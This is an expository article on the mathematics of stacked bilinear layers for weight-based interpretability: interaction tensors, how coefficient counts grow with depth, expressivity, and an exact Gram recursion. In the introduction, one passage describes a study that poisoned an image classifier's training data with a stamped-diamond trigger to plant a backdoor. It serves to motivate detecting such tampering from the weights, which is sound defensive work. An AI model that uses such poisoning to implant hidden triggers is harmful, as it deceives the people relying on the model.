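# Stacked Bilinear Layers: Coefficient Growth with Depth and Truncated Tensor Contraction

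## Bilinear layers and their interaction tensors

A bilinear layer in a neural network applies two linear maps to its input, multiplies the results entry by entry, and mixes the products with a third linear map. It has no activation function, the fixed nonlinear function (such as ReLU) that most networks apply to each number separately. Each output is a polynomial of degree two in the inputs, and a stack of these layers computes a polynomial of higher degree. Adding and multiplying the weights gives the polynomial's coefficients, so in principle one can determine the network's function without running it.

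That prospect appeals to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to break trained networks into parts a person can understand. Most of this work involves running a network on a dataset and studying the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, so the results depend on the dataset. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, give an example of what this can miss. They planted a backdoor in a one-layer bilinear classifier of house-number photographs by stamping a small black diamond on a tenth of the training images and relabelling those images as the digit 9. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then scored how sharply snapshots of the model from before the attack separate from snapshots after it. Outputs on clean images scored only 0.09. Comparing the weights, which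 requires no images, gave 0.24, and comparing just the part of the weights behind the output for 9 gave 0.43. Outputs on stamped images scored 0.62, but only someone who already knows the trigger can make those images.

An activation function between two layers makes their weights hard to interpret. Two linear layers with matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are equivalent to the single matrix $W_2W_1$. With a ReLU between them, a single matrix is valid only for inputs that activate the same units, and $h$ units can have up to $2^h$ on-off patterns, each with its own matrix. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, describes this problem as circular. A ReLU layer multiplies $Wx$ by a vector of zeros and ones, and the only general way to get that vector is to run the layer on the input, which is the computation to be explained. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce,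 Dooms and Rigg, 2024) notes that nonlinear activations also typically create interactions of every order among the inputs.

### The layer and its core

In symbols, a bilinear layer is

$$y = D\big((Lx)\odot(Rx)\big),$$

where $\odot$ is the elementwise product and $D$, $L$ and $R$ are weight matrices. If $x$ has $n$ entries and $y$ has $K$, the matrix $L$ and the matrix $R$ each have $n$ columns and $r$ rows, with $r$ up to the designer, and $D$ has $K$ rows and $r$ columns. The layer is a stripped-down gated linear unit, a type now common in language models, which sends one of the two linear maps through an activation function before multiplying. Leaving the activation out costs surprisingly little. In six-layer language models that Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained on simple children's stories, the bilinear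 version was about 6% less data-efficient than SwiGLU, a popular gated unit, and practically level with it when both had the same training time.

To see what one output does, write out the matrix products. The $m$-th entry of $Lx$ is $\sum_j L_{mj}x_j$, the $m$-th entry of $Rx$ is $\sum_k R_{mk}x_k$, and $D$ adds up their products:

$$y_i=\sum_m D_{im}\Big(\sum_j L_{mj}x_j\Big)\Big(\sum_k R_{mk}x_k\Big)=\sum_{j,k}A_{ijk}\,x_jx_k,\qquad A_{ijk}=\sum_m D_{im}L_{mj}R_{mk}.$$

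The three-index array $A$ fully determines what the layer computes. Its entry $A_{ijk}$ is the weight of the product $x_jx_k$ in output $i$.

Take a layer with two inputs and one output:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad R=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad D=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

It computes $x_1(x_1+4x_2)+x_2\cdot x_2 = x_1^2+4x_1x_2+x_2^2$. With a single output, the core is a 2-by-2 matrix, and the formula gives $\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$. The entry for "$x_1$ times $x_2$" is 4, and the entry for "$x_2$ times $x_1$" is 0.

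Nothing in the function forces that choice, since $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same number. The 4 could just as well go half to one position and half to the other, which gives

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad y=x^\top Qx .$$

The same step works for every output of every bilinear layer. For each $i$, the entries $A_{ijk}$ form an $n$-by-$n$ matrix, the interaction matrix of that output. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part (equal to its transpose) and an antisymmetric part (equal to minus its transpose). In the antisymmetric part, the entries at $(j,k)$ and $(k,j)$ are opposite and both multiply $x_jx_k$, so they cancel for every input. Replacing $A_{ijk}$ by $\tfrac12(A_{ijk}+A_{ikj})$ therefore leaves the function unchanged. Two layers compute the same polynomials exactly when their symmetrised cores agree, even if their matrices $L$ and $R$ differ (for example,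 because they are swapped).

### The constant input

A layer of this kind can only form products of pairs. It has no way to produce a plain $x_1$ or a fixed offset, and it gives $x$ and $-x$ the same output. The remedy is to append a constant and feed the layer the lifted input $\tilde x=(1,x)$, so that $1\cdot x_1$ supplies a linear term and $1\cdot 1$ a constant. The product $(x_1+3)(x_2-1)$, for example, is a bilinear layer on $(1,x_1,x_2)$ with $L=(3,1,0)$ and $R=(-1,0,1)$, and it expands to $x_1x_2-x_1+3x_2-3$. In the symmetrised interaction matrix, the corner entry holds the constant $-3$, the rest of the first row and column holds the linear weights at half strength (each appears twice), and the remaining block holds the true interactions:

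$$\begin{pmatrix}-3&-\tfrac12&\tfrac32\\-\tfrac12&0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac32&\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Lifting the input by appending a constant is a compact way to include biases, the constant offsets that ordinary layers also have. Biases matter little in a single layer, and Pearce and co-authors left them out of most of their experiments without harm. They matter more in a stack. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) notes that without the constant, a stack of $L$ layers can only express terms of degree exactly $2^L$, which hurts generalisation because real problems often depend on low-degree terms. With the constant, the stack can express terms of every degree up to $2^L$. From here on, $x$ stands for the lifted input wherever a constant is needed.

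### Tensors, diagrams and the singular value decomposition

A tensor here is an array of numbers, and its order is the number of indices it has. A vector has order one, a matrix two, and a core three. Formulas with many indices are hard to read, so people who work with them often draw diagrams instead. This notation comes from physics, and *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) applies it to the circuits of language models. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) draws each tensor as a circle with one leg for each index. A core is then a circle with three legs, for example one pointing up for the output and two pointing down for the inputs.

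Joining two legs means contraction: match up an index of one tensor with an index of another and sum over it, leaving the remaining indices free, as Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, define it. Matrix multiplication is the simplest case. Contracting $Q$ with the vector $x=(2,1)$ gives $(4,5)$, and contracting that with $x$ once more gives $13$, which is indeed $x_1^2+4x_1x_2+x_2^2$ at this input. So running a bilinear layer means attaching a copy of $x$ to each of the two lower legs of its core. Tensors can also contract with themselves. Joining one leg of $Q$ to one leg of a second copy gives

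$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},$$

and joining the two legs that are left adds up the diagonal, $5+5=10$.

That 10 is the squared Frobenius norm of $Q$. The Frobenius norm of a tensor of any order is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here $\sqrt{1+4+4+1}=\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. It is a natural measure of how large a tensor is, or how far apart two tensors are, but tensors that compute the same function can have different norms. The unsymmetrised core from before, $\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, computes the same polynomial as $Q$ but has norm $\sqrt{18}\approx4.24$. The difference in squared norm, 8, comes from its antisymmetric part, which has no effect on any output.

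The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into a sum of simple pieces in order of strength. Each piece is a number $\sigma\ge0$, the singular value, times a matrix $uv^\top$ that has entries $u_jv_k$ for two unit vectors $u$ and $v$. The vectors $u$ of different pieces are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vectors $v$. For the example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=3\cdot\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+1\cdot\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

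with singular values 3 and 1. Their squares add up to 10, the squared Frobenius norm again, as they do for every matrix. The squares are also the eigenvalues of the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$ above, so one can get singular values by contracting a matrix with itself and never handling the pieces one by one.

The number of pieces with nonzero $\sigma$ is the rank of the matrix. By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the $\rho$ pieces with the largest $\sigma$ gives the closest matrix of rank $\rho$ in the Frobenius norm, and the squared error is the sum of the squared singular values left out. Keeping one piece of $Q$ gives a matrix with $1.5$ in every position, at distance 1 from $Q$, or about 32% of the norm of $Q$. As a function, this approximation is $1.5(x_1+x_2)^2$. At $x=(1,1)$ it equals the layer's output, 6, but at $x=(1,-1)$ it gives 0 while the layer outputs $-2$.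 The Frobenius error combines the error over all directions, so the error on real inputs also depends on where those inputs lie.

The SVD has no equally clean counterpart for tensors with three or more indices. Suppose we approximate such a tensor by a sum of a given number of terms, each a product of vectors with one vector per index. As Tarasov and colleagues note, a best approximation of this form may not exist. The usual workaround is to split the indices into two groups and treat the tensor as a matrix. A core with $K$ outputs and $n$ inputs becomes a $K \times n^2$ matrix, to which the SVD applies.

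### What one layer gives up

All of this is easy with a single layer because the core fits in memory. For example, a bilinear digit classifier with 300 inputs to its layer and ten outputs has a core of 900,000 numbers.

Sharkey's note showed that when the input to a bilinear layer is a sum of features, such as $x=a_1d_1+a_2d_2$, the output is a sum over pairs of features: $d_1$ with itself, $d_1$ with $d_2$ in both orders, and $d_2$ with itself. An analyst can study each pair separately and add up the results. In a ReLU layer, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once, and no such sum exists. The note is purely theoretical and leaves open whether the pairs are meaningful in a trained network.

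Pearce, Dooms and their co-authors looked. Their method starts from a direction of interest in the output, such as the score for the digit 3, and adds up the interaction matrices of the layer with the corresponding weights to get one symmetric matrix $Q$. They then take the eigenvectors of $Q$, the directions that the matrix merely stretches, each by a factor $\lambda$ that is its eigenvalue. For a symmetric matrix these directions are perpendicular, and the output becomes

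$$x^\top Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i^\top x)^2 ,$$

a weighted sum of squares with no cross terms. The running example turns into $1.5(x_1+x_2)^2-0.5(x_1-x_2)^2$, with eigenvalues 3 and $-1$. Apart from the signs these are the singular values, so keeping the eigenvectors with the largest $|\lambda|$ is the best low-rank approximation of $Q$.

On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were non-negligible. Projected back to pixels, the leading eigenvector for a digit looked like a typical stroke of that digit or like the whole digit, and repeated training runs produced similar eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. In the earlier *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues kept ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% of accuracy. MNIST is an easy test, since even linear models do well on it. A task with a known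 answer, which Pearce and colleagues took from a public interpretability challenge, gives more persuasive evidence. A classifier had to answer "true" for images close to one particular handwritten 1 or to its photographic negative. They trained a bilinear network on this task and found one large positive eigenvalue in its decomposition, whose eigenvector computed the similarity to the hidden target. Here the biases did matter, because the network needed a threshold.

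The evidence from language models is weaker. The paper describes a small circuit in one of the six-layer models that responds to words such as "not" and changes the sentiment of the predicted next word from negative to positive. Two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 0.62 and $-0.66$, reproduced the relevant feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66. The paper calls this example cherry-picked. Across many output features in larger models, two eigenvectors usually gave correlations above 0.75, counting only inputs on which the feature was active. The features came from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn a dictionary of directions from activations, so the analysis still depends on the dataset. Training one such autoencoder sixteen times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. Part of the apparent simplicity of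 the weights therefore depends on a good choice of output directions. Inside a deep network, one layer's weights do not determine that choice, so it would have to come from the later layers.

### Composing two layers

Suppose a first layer with core $A$ computes $z$ from $x$, and a second layer with core $B$ computes $y$ from $z$. Substituting one formula into the other gives

$$y_i=\sum_{j,k,s,t}T_{ijkst}\,x_jx_kx_sx_t,\qquad T_{ijkst}=\sum_{p,q}B_{ipq}A_{pjk}A_{qst}.$$

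The result is a tensor with five indices, one for the output and four for the inputs. In the diagram, each lower leg of $B$ connects to a copy of $A$. Because there is no activation function between the two layers, they combine into one tensor, just as two matrices multiply into one matrix.

Symmetrising each layer on its own does not symmetrise the stack. Let $z_1=x_1^2+4x_1x_2+x_2^2$, as in the running example, and $z_2=x_1x_2$, and let the second layer output $y=z_1z_2=x_1^3x_2+4x_1^2x_2^2+x_1x_2^3$. Six positions in the table correspond to $x_1^2x_2^2$, one for each ordering of the indices 1, 1, 2, 2. With both cores symmetrised, four of those positions hold 1 and the other two hold 0, because $z_2$ contains no squares. A fully symmetric table would have $\tfrac23$ in all six. The Frobenius norm of $T$ therefore again includes a contribution that does not affect the function.

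*Weight-based Decomposition* extends the eigenvector method to two layers by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first and decomposing again. In a two-layer MNIST network, most digits had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. The first-layer eigenvectors below them suggested a way of telling true sixes from lookalikes, though this is only a hypothesis. But each second-layer eigenvector produces a full set of first-layer eigenvectors, which at width 300 makes 90,000 for each digit. Pearce and colleagues expected that the method would not scale to large models without improvement. A third layer brings the global tensor to nine indices, and each further layer doubles the number of input indices.

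## How the number of coefficients grows with depth

Each layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, and therefore the number of input indices. Let the lifted input be $\tilde x=(x_0,x_1,\dots,x_d)$ with $x_0=1$, and for now treat $x_0$ as a variable. The first layer adds up products of two linear functions of $\tilde x$, so every term in its outputs has degree 2. Suppose every term leaving layer $\ell$ has degree $2^\ell$. In the next layer, the matrices $L$ and $R$ only form weighted sums, which keep the degree at $2^\ell$. The elementwise product multiplies two of these polynomials, giving degree $2^\ell+2^\ell=2^{\ell+1}$, and the matrix $D$ again only forms weighted sums. By induction, the degree after $\ell$ layers is $2^\ell$, so four layers give degree 16.

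Setting $x_0=1$ at the end turns a term such as $x_0^3x_1$ into $x_1$, which is how lower-degree terms appear. The proof still holds for stacks that append a new 1 at every layer, because that 1 also equals $x_0^{2^\ell}$. The degree bound $2^L$ is tight, since a stack that squares $x_1$ at every layer outputs $x_1^{2^L}$.

### A two-layer stack by hand

Take two inputs and a first layer that computes

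$$z_1=(x_1+1)(x_2+1),\qquad z_2=x_1(x_1-x_2).$$

Let the second layer form a single product, $y=z_1(z_2+2)$. Expanding the first layer gives $z_1=x_1x_2+x_1+x_2+1$ and $z_2=x_1^2-x_1x_2$. Multiplying out the second layer and collecting terms gives

$$y=x_1^3x_2-x_1^2x_2^2+x_1^3-x_1x_2^2+x_1^2+x_1x_2+2x_1+2x_2+2 .$$

At $x=(2,1)$ the layers give $z_1=6$, $z_2=2$ and $y=24$, and the expanded formula also gives 24.

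A polynomial of degree at most 4 in two variables has 15 possible coefficients: one constant, two linear, three quadratic, four cubic and five quartic. Nine of them are nonzero here. The expansion produced two $x_1^2x_2$ terms with opposite signs, which cancelled.

The global tensor of the same stack has four input indices with three values each, so it has $3^4=81$ entries. There are more entries than coefficients because each order of the factors in a term has its own entry. The term $x_1x_2$ is $1\cdot1\cdot x_1\cdot x_2$, whose factors have 12 different orders, so 12 entries contribute to its coefficient. Only one entry contributes to the coefficient of $x_1^4$.

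The stack stores 23 weights, 16 in the first layer (two 2-by-3 matrices and a 2-by-2 matrix) and 7 in the second. At this size the weights outnumber the coefficients, but that reverses quickly as the network grows.

### Tensor entries, distinct coefficients and stored weights

With $d$ inputs and $L$ layers, each of the $2^L$ input indices takes $d+1$ values, so the global tensor has $(d+1)^{2^L}$ entries per output.

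To count distinct coefficients, ignore the order of the factors. A term is then a choice of how many of its $2^L$ factors are $x_0$, how many are $x_1$, and so on. Draw the factors as stars and separate the variables with $d$ bars. For two inputs and degree 4, the row ★★|★|★ means $x_0^2x_1x_2$. Every term corresponds to one such row of $d+2^L$ symbols, and choosing which symbols are stars gives

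$$\binom{d+2^L}{2^L}$$

coefficients per output. In the example this is $\binom64=15$. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the fact that symmetric tensors and polynomials match one to one, so these coefficients are also exactly the free numbers that remain after symmetrising the global tensor.

Suppose every layer has $d$ outputs and forms $d$ products from its lifted input, which has $d+1$ entries. Then the matrices $L$ and $R$ have $d(d+1)$ weights each and $D$ has $d^2$, for a total of $3d^2+2d$ per layer. The number of stored weights therefore grows only linearly with depth.

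The table gives all three counts for a toy network with 10 inputs, a network of width 256, and a network with 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit. The first two counts are for one output, while the weight count covers the whole stack with all $d$ outputs.

| Inputs $d$ | Layers $L$ | Tensor entries, per output | Distinct coefficients, per output | Stored weights, whole stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
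| 10 | 1 | 121 | 66 | 320 |
| 10 | 2 | 14,641 | 1,001 | 640 |
| 10 | 3 | $2.1\times10^{8}$ | 43,758 | 960 |
| 10 | 4 | $4.6\times10^{16}$ | $5.3\times10^{6}$ | 1,280 |
| 256 | 1 | 66,049 | 33,153 | 197,120 |
| 256 | 2 | $4.4\times10^{9}$ | $1.9\times10^{8}$ | 394,240 |
| 256 | 3 | $1.9\times10^{19}$ | $5.3\times10^{14}$ | 591,360 |
| 256 | 4 | $3.6\times10^{38}$ | $2.7\times10^{25}$ | 788,480 |
| 784 | 1 | 616,225 | 308,505 | 1,845,536 |
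| 784 | 2 | $3.8\times10^{11}$ | $1.6\times10^{10}$ | 3,691,072 |
| 784 | 3 | $1.4\times10^{23}$ | $3.7\times10^{18}$ | 5,536,608 |
| 784 | 4 | $2.1\times10^{46}$ | $1.2\times10^{33}$ | 7,382,144 |

Merging entries that differ only in order reduces the number of coefficients, because a term whose factors are all different has $(2^L)!$ orders, and with many inputs most terms are of this kind. At width 256, merging reduces the number by a factor of about 23 with two layers, 36,000 with three and $10^{13}$ with four. The number of coefficients before merging grows much faster than this factor, so the merged number still rises steeply with depth.

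### Where explicit expansion stops

At width 256, storing the coefficients of one output in single precision (4 bytes per number) takes 133 kilobytes for one layer and 744 megabytes for two. A two-layer classifier with ten outputs needs 7.4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. With three layers, one output needs 2.1 petabytes, or more than a thousand two-terabyte disks. With four layers, one output needs $1.1\times10^{26}$ bytes, while the weights of the four-layer stack take 3.2 megabytes.

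So at this width explicit expansion is feasible only up to two layers. The house-number classifier that Dooms and colleagues analysed has three bilinear layers of width 256. Working directly on 784 pixels takes even more memory, with two layers already needing 64 gigabytes for each digit.

A toy model with ten inputs can be expanded to greater depth. The coefficients for one output take 21 megabytes with four layers, 5.9 gigabytes with five and 2.9 terabytes with six. The raw tensor takes 857 megabytes with three layers and 184 petabytes with four. Someone who stores coefficients instead of tensor entries can therefore test a shortcut against the full expansion on ten inputs and up to about five layers.

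Practical networks are much deeper than those discussed so far. *Deep Tree Tensor Networks* (Nie, 2025) trains image models with 34 to 56 blocks, each of which multiplies two linear maps of its input and adds the input back. The models have between 7.1 and 35.9 million weights. Some versions include layer normalisation, a rescaling step that makes the output no longer a polynomial. Without it, the output of the 34-block model is a polynomial of degree $2^{34}$, about 17 billion.

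### Doubly exponential, up to a point

Each extra layer squares the number of tensor entries, because $(d+1)^{2^{L+1}}$ is the square of $(d+1)^{2^L}$. The count is exponential in the degree, and the degree is exponential in the depth, so the count is doubly exponential in the depth.

For the distinct coefficients this needs a qualification. Write $n=2^L$ for the degree. A standard bound on binomials gives

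$$\binom{d+n}{n}\ \ge\ \Big(\frac{d+n}{n}\Big)^n ,$$

and as long as $n\le d$ the right-hand side is at least $2^n$. In that range the growth really is doubly exponential in depth. Once the degree is well above the number of inputs, the same binomial behaves like $n^d/d!$, which is only a power of the degree. Another layer then multiplies the count by something close to $2^d$ instead of roughly squaring it. The ten-input toy is already in this regime: going from four layers to five multiplies its coefficients by 277, the next layer by 488 and the one after by 688, with 1,024 as the limit.

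This helps little at realistic widths. With 256 inputs, the degree reaches the number of inputs only at eight layers, when each output already has about $5\times10^{152}$ coefficients.

### The polynomials a stack can reach

A four-layer stack of width 256 has fewer than 800,000 weights, while each of its outputs has $2.7\times10^{25}$ coefficients. The weights therefore cannot produce most choices of coefficients, and the coefficients they do produce must satisfy a great many constraints.

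The worked example shows where the constraints come from. If the 1 in $x_2+1$ is replaced by an adjustable weight $c$, so that $z_1=(x_1+1)(x_2+c)$, the coefficients of $x_1^3$ and $x_1^2$ become $c$, that of $x_1^2x_2$ becomes $1-c$, that of $x_1x_2$ becomes $2-c$, and those of $x_1$ and the constant become $2c$. Changing $c$ therefore changes six coefficients at once, in fixed proportions. The dimension of the reachable set is the number of independent directions in which the coefficients can move as all the weights vary. Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, proposed this dimension as a measure of what an architecture can express. They compute it by choosing random weights, finding the derivative of each coefficient with respect to each weight, and taking the rank of the resulting matrix.

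Their networks apply a linear map, raise each number to a fixed power, apply another linear map, and so on. With squaring as the power, this is a bilinear stack in which the matrix $L$ and the matrix $R$ of each layer are equal. One of their examples is small enough to follow completely. It has two inputs, two squared units and three outputs:

$$y_k=a_k(w_{11}x_1+w_{12}x_2)^2+b_k(w_{21}x_1+w_{22}x_2)^2,\qquad k=1,2,3.$$

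The network cannot produce every set of three quadratics in two variables, even though it has 10 weights and the quadratics have only 9 coefficients. All three outputs are linear combinations of the same two squares, so at least one output is a linear combination of the other two, and the 3-by-3 matrix of their coefficients always has determinant zero. For instance, the network can never output $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$ together. Its reachable set has dimension 8, two less than the number of weights, because scaling up either squared unit's input weights and scaling down its output weights to match leaves the outputs unchanged.

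Kileel and colleagues prove that the number of weights minus the number of these rescalings is an upper bound on the dimension for any such network. The true dimension can be lower. A network with three inputs, two squared units and one output has 8 weights and two rescalings, so the bound is 6, but its dimension is 5. The extra dimension is lost because $u^2+v^2$ does not change when $u$ and $v$ rotate into each other. Algebraists call architectures with such a loss defective. According to *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026), nobody yet has a systematic description of which architectures are defective.

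Squaring is a hard case for the theory because many of the theorems need high powers. A result by Massarenti and Mella (2025), in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*, guarantees that there is no defect if the power is at least twice the layer's width minus one. At width 256 that would mean raising each number to the power 511. A theorem by Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks*, does cover squaring, provided that all layers, including input and output, have the same width $d$. They start with the network whose matrices are all the identity, which just raises each input to a high power, and show that the only other weights computing that function are rescaled and reordered copies. Typical functions cannot have more spare freedom in their weights than this one does, so the upper bound is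 exact. With $L$ squarings the dimension is

$$(L+1)d^2-Ld .$$

For two squarings at width 256 this is 196,096. Leaving out the constant input, such a network's outputs have about $4.7\times10^{10}$ coefficients in total.

A two-layer bilinear stack can compute every polynomial that a squaring stack of the same width can, so the squaring stack's dimension, 196,096, is a lower bound for the bilinear stack's. For an upper bound, multiplying the first layer's $D$ into the second layer's $L$ and $R$ leaves five square matrices with $5d^2$ weights in total. Each of the $2d$ products allows two independent rescalings, one for each factor, so at most $5d^2-4d=326,656$ dimensions remain. The two-layer stack therefore has between four and seven independent directions for every million coefficients. Randomly perturbing the coefficients almost certainly gives a polynomial that no two-layer stack of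 this width computes.

Networks with very few inputs are a misleading guide to larger ones. Kileel and colleagues found that squaring networks with two inputs, one output, no constant and at most eight units per layer can cover a region of full dimension among the polynomials of degree 256, but those polynomials have only 257 coefficients. With more inputs, depth cannot make up for a narrow layer. If any hidden layer has at most $2d-2$ units, where $d$ is now the number of inputs, then every sufficiently deep network containing that layer falls short of full dimension, however wide the other layers are. With 256 inputs, a sufficiently deep network therefore needs more than 510 units in every hidden layer to reach full dimension.

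### What thinness allows

The constraints help analysis because the weights describe the polynomial completely and compactly. We can compute some exact properties of the function directly from the cores, without listing its coefficients.

The compactness depends on keeping the layers. Flattening a deep stack would turn it into a single sum of products, each multiplying $2^L$ linear functions of the input. *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) reviews results on sum-product networks, which alternate weighted sums with products much as bilinear stacks do. Almost every function that a deep sum-product network computes at modest size needs exponentially many terms in the flat form. This strongly suggests that flattening a bilinear stack also takes exponentially many terms, but it doesn't prove it, because a bilinear stack repeats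 the same core at every node of a layer, and a statement about almost all networks need not hold for such a special family.

Even when a deep stack has a short description, a single coefficient can be hard to compute. Suppose a stack multiplies together $n=2^L$ linear functions of $n$ inputs, first in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on. The coefficient of $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$ in the result is a sum of $n!$ terms, one for each way of picking a different input from each function. Each term is the product of the matching weights. This sum is the permanent of the weight matrix, and no known algorithm computes it in time polynomial in $n$.

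The dimension formula also limits how much compression to expect from the architecture alone. In the squaring network with two layers, 196,096 of the 196,608 weights are independent, so a typical network of that shape has no smaller equivalent. A bilinear stack has more redundant weights, since one can absorb its inner $D$ matrices, but the remaining weights could still be nearly all necessary. If a trained stack can be compressed much further than that, the reason must be the particular weights that training found.

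## What can be computed exactly without writing out the tensor

Beyond two layers, a stack's coefficients no longer fit in memory at realistic widths, so exact properties of a deep stack have to be computed directly from the cores. Some take a few matrix multiplications at any depth, while others seem to need nearly all the coefficients. Drawing the stack as a tree shows the difference.

### The stack as a tree

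In the diagram of a two-layer stack, each lower leg of the second layer's core connects to a copy of the first layer's core. Deeper stacks repeat this pattern. A three-layer stack has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 cores and eight free legs at the bottom, one for each copy of the input. A stack of $L$ layers has $2^L-1$ cores and $2^L$ free legs at the bottom. Physicists call this kind of diagram a tree tensor network. The joined legs are its bonds, and the bond dimension is the number of values a bond's index can take, here the width $h$.

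Dooms and colleagues explain the unfolding in terms of copying. A bilinear layer copies its input and then applies a map that is linear in each copy, so copying is the stack's only nonlinear operation. Moving all the copying down to the input leaves a linear map acting on the product of $2^L$ copies of $x$, and norms, inner products and singular values are defined for linear maps.

Attaching $x$ to every free leg and contracting upwards gives the network's output on $x$. The cores in a layer are identical and receive identical inputs, so one evaluation per layer is enough. At width 256 that takes about 200,000 multiplications per layer, as in the ordinary forward pass.

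A single entry of the global tensor is almost as easy to compute. The entry with indices $j_1,\dots,j_{2^L}$ is the result of contracting the $k$-th free leg, for every $k$, with the vector that has a 1 in position $j_k$ and zeros elsewhere. For example, the stack from the first section has $z_1=x_1^2+4x_1x_2+x_2^2$, $z_2=x_1x_2$ and $y=z_1z_2$, with both cores symmetrised. For its entry $(1,2,1,2)$, each copy of the lower core receives the index pair $(1,2)$ and returns $z=(2,\tfrac12)$, and the top core returns $\tfrac12(2\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot2)=1$.

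The lower cores now receive different inputs, so computing an arbitrary entry can take $2^L-1$ core evaluations. This is still only proportional to the number of indices that specify the entry. If all but $k$ of the indices select the constant 1, most branches of the tree are identical and the entry takes at most $(k+1)L$ evaluations.

This is a problem about arithmetic circuits, which compute polynomials using additions and multiplications. *New Algorithms and Hard Instances for Non-Commutative Computation* (2014) considers circuits in which $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ count as different terms, and shows that computing one coefficient of degree $d$ takes a number of operations proportional to $d^3$ times the size of the circuit. A tree entry is a coefficient of this kind. When the variables commute, the coefficients for all orderings of a term add up to a single coefficient, which is much harder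 to compute.

### The Gram recursion

The inner product of two tensors of the same shape is the sum of the products of matching entries. For two stacks $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$ of equal depth, with global tensors $A$ and $B$, the inner product joins every free leg of one tree to the matching leg of the other. The full sum has as many terms as the tensor has entries, but the tree shape lets us compute it in $L$ steps.

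Let $G^{(\ell)}_{pq}$ be the inner product between the part of the first tree that computes output $p$ of layer $\ell$ and the part of the second tree that computes output $q$ of layer $\ell$. At the very bottom, $G^{(0)}$ is the identity matrix, because an index only matches itself. One layer up, each part consists of a core with two branches below it. The indices under the left branches and those under the right branches are separate, so we can sum over them separately, and each sum is an entry of the matrix from the layer below:

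$$G^{(\ell)}_{pq}=\sum_{j,k,j',k'}A^{(\ell)}_{pjk}\;G^{(\ell-1)}_{jj'}\;G^{(\ell-1)}_{kk'}\;B^{(\ell)}_{qj'k'} .$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}$ and $B^{(\ell)}$ are the cores of layer $\ell$. The trace of the last matrix, $G^{(L)}$, sums over matching outputs and gives $\langle A\,|\,B\rangle$, which is the squared Frobenius norm when both trees are the same.

We need not even build the cores. Substituting $A_{pjk}=\sum_m D_{pm}L_{mj}R_{mk}$ turns the sums over $j$ and $j'$ into the matrix product $L_{\mathcal A}GL_{\mathcal B}^\top$, and those over $k$ and $k'$ into $R_{\mathcal A}GR_{\mathcal B}^\top$. Symmetrising the cores adds a version in which the two lower legs of one core have changed places. Doing this for only one of the two stacks is enough, because both legs carry the same matrix $G$ and swapping the legs of both cores at once changes nothing. The result is

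$$G^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\,D_{\mathcal A}\Big[(L_{\mathcal A}GL_{\mathcal B}^\top)\odot(R_{\mathcal A}GR_{\mathcal B}^\top)+(L_{\mathcal A}GR_{\mathcal B}^\top)\odot(R_{\mathcal A}GL_{\mathcal B}^\top)\Big]D_{\mathcal B}^\top ,$$

with $G=G^{(\ell-1)}$ on the right. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give this algorithm as four matrix products, two elementwise products and one final product for each layer. Each of the matrix products involves three matrices, but they share factors, so a layer takes eight ordinary matrix multiplications. At width 256 that is about $1.3\times10^8$ scalar multiplications. A three-layer stack needs some $4\times10^8$, less than a second on a laptop, although each of its outputs has $1.9\times10^{19}$ tensor entries.

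The layer from the first section, with $L=I$, $R=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ and $D=(1\;\;1)$, shows the steps. Its products are

$$LL^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad RR^\top=\begin{pmatrix}17&4\\4&1\end{pmatrix},\quad LR^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix},\quad RL^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the first two matrices entry by entry gives 17 and 1 on the diagonal, and multiplying the last two gives 1 and 1. Using $D$ to sum the entries of each product gives 18 and 2. Half their total, 10, is the squared norm of the symmetrised core, and 18 is the squared norm of the unsymmetrised one.

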